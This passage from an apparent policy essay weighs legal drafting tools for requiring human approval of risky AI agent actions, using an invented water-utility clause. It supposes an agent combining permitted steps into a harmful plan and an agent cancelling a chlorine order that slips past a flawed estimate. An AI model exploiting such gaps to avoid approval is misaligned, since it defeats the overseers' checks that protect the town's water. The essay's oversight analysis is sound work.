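| Rebuttable presumption | Cancelling a chemical order counts as dangerous unless the operator shows otherwise | Until the operator has the evidence, with the duty applying meanwhile |
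| Safe harbour | The agent may flush a pipe for five minutes without approval | Until the council withdraws an exemption that proves dangerous |
| Advance ruling | The operator may ask the council whether a planned action needs approval | Until the council answers |
| Update power | The council's engineer may add actions to the list | Until the engineer notices the danger and completes the procedure |

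An illustrative list gives people familiar cases to compare with their own. It fails if they treat the list as exhaustive, and there is constant pressure to make it so. OSHA's proposal on inherent risks contains an illustrative list of sectors, but OSHA also asked the public whether the list should be exclusive. The choice of examples also matters. HMRC's guidance on the GAAR includes many acceptable arrangements, so an adviser can see what is allowed as well as what is not.

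A rebuttable presumption decides which side loses when evidence is missing. The EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk creates one, because the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the model. The presumption doesn't cover models below the threshold, so the Act also lets the Commission designate smaller models. Rebuttal may be nearly impossible in practice, since capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. But if regulators accepted weak evidence, the presumption would achieve little.

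A safe harbour protects anyone who meets stated conditions. It is a list of permitted actions, so an actor can try to assemble a harmful plan from permitted steps. The drafter can withdraw the protection when the actor knows of a danger, but this makes the protection less certain. HMRC's *Information about the General Anti-Abuse Rule* describes a weaker version, which treats consistency with established practice that HMRC has accepted as one factor to consider.

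An employer that follows industry practice can still violate the general duty clause. After an earlier whale attack in San Diego, California's inspectors called SeaWorld a recognised leader that followed industry standards, but they also warned that nobody could guarantee trainers' safety in the water. SeaWorld could not rely on this praise, or on the lack of a state citation, when it later contested a federal one.

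### Advance rulings and update powers

An advance ruling tells one party how the law applies to a plan before it acts. HMRC calls some of its rulings non-statutory clearances. How far a taxpayer can rely on one is a problem, and Tax Journal refers its readers to a guide on it. A published ruling can also inform other people. In the SeaWorld case, the court cited OSHA letters from 1997 and 2005 on theatres and amusement parks as evidence that the agency had long regulated entertainment.

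A ruling is reliable only if the facts behind it are accurate and current. A developer may describe an AI agent accurately in March and then update it in April. A council also couldn't rule separately on each of the 1,000 actions that the waterworks agent takes in a month, so rulings on agents would have to cover classes of action. Some bodies don't take questions. The GAAR panel, for example, considers only the cases that HMRC refers to it, so a taxpayer can't ask for its opinion in advance.

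A delegated update power lets officials change a list without new legislation, as the European Commission can under Article 7 of the AI Act. The speed of the change depends on the procedure. In July 2025 OSHA proposed changes to its rules on more than a dozen hazardous substances. Mondaq's *OSHA Announces Public Hearings This Summer For Over 20 Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that public hearings would start on 19 August 2026, more than 13 months later. These proposals mostly relax requirements, so the wait probably endangered nobody, but a new AI hazard would do a lot of damage in that time.

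Emergency additions, like the UK's 12-month drug bans, can take effect before consultation. Removing an entry should be slower than adding one, because operators lose some time on approvals if the council wrongly adds an action, but the town may lose its water if the council wrongly removes one.

### The water-supply standard, redrafted

The council could combine several of these tools in a new clause, again invented for this example.

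> Clause C.
>
> 1. The agent must obtain a human operator's approval before taking any action that, if nobody noticed and corrected it, would have at least a 1 in 200 chance of depriving more than 10,000 people of safe water for a total of more than 24 hours in any week. Actions that are part of one plan count as one action.
>
> 2. Such actions include, without limitation, stopping all the main pumps at once, setting the chlorine dose below the legal minimum, and letting untreated water into the mains.
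>
> 3. The agent needs no approval to open a valve for up to five minutes to flush a pipe, or to change an order for supplies if confirmed deliveries will keep at least 30 days' stock of every treatment chemical on site. This exemption does not apply if the operator has reason to believe the action meets the test in paragraph 1.
>
> 4. An action that appears in neither paragraph 2 nor paragraph 3 counts as meeting the test unless a water engineer has recorded an estimate that shows otherwise.
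>
> 5. The council's engineer may add actions to paragraph 2 or remove them from paragraph 3 with immediate effect. Such a change lapses after six months unless the council confirms it. The council must consult the public before any change that reduces the need for approval.

Paragraph 1 replaces "could foreseeably" with a number. It adds up the hours in a week, so the agent can't avoid the test by restoring the water for an hour each day. It also leaves out the chance that somebody will notice a mistake, because approval is the step meant to catch mistakes. The examples in paragraph 2 come after the general test and are all clearly dangerous, which reduces the problems that arose in the Yates and Johnson cases. Paragraph 4 is a rebuttable presumption, so the first decision isn't left to the agent, and an operator gains nothing by not investigating.

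The agent, told to cut costs, tries to cancel the standing order for chlorine. Paragraph 2 doesn't name this action. Paragraph 3 doesn't exempt it, because the plant would have no confirmed deliveries to keep its stock up. A simpler exemption for any plant with 30 days' stock in its tank would have allowed the cancellation, and the tank would have run dry a month later. The agent has to ask unless an engineer has recorded an estimate.

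Suppose an engineer has made an estimate using the earlier figures. There is a 1 in 5 chance that no other supplier can deliver in time and a 1 in 20 chance that the emergency connection to the next town fails. Together these give 1 in 100, which is twice the limit, so the agent must still ask. If the engineer remembers that a storm could cause both failures, the estimate rises to 1 in 10. Overlooking that link doesn't change the answer here, although it did in the earlier calculation.

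A worse mistake would still get past the clause. If the engineer believed that suppliers fail only 1 time in 20, the estimate would be 1 in 400 and the agent could cancel the order without asking. The council's engineer could add chemical orders to paragraph 2 within a day, but only after somebody found the error. The clause also still permits an action that leaves 9,000 people without water for a week, because the council kept the threshold at 10,000.

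### What Clause C costs operators

Under Clause A, an operator only had to look at the log. Suppose paragraph 3 exempts 950 of the agent's 1,000 monthly actions, paragraph 2 lists 10, and neither paragraph covers the other 40. At first the operator has to consider 50 requests a month, which takes 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each.

Engineers' estimates can reduce this work. If the 40 unlisted actions are of eight kinds and an engineer needs three hours to assess each kind, the estimates take 24 hours. If six kinds, accounting for 30 of the actions, are below the limit, the operator is left with 20 requests and five hours of work a month. The time saved makes up for the time spent on the estimates in a little over three months, but the engineer has to revisit them whenever a supplier changes or the developer updates the agent.

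Other burdens are harder to measure in hours. Someone has to be on call at night, and an urgent repair may have to wait for an answer. The exemption for supply orders encourages the plant to store more chlorine, which costs money and makes a leak more dangerous. Operators will also need legal advice about what belongs to "one plan" and when they have "reason to believe" that an exempt action is dangerous.

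A city utility already employs water engineers, but a small town may have to hire one by the hour. If the town can't afford the estimates, its operator will keep receiving all 50 requests a month, nearly all harmless, and may start approving them without reading them.
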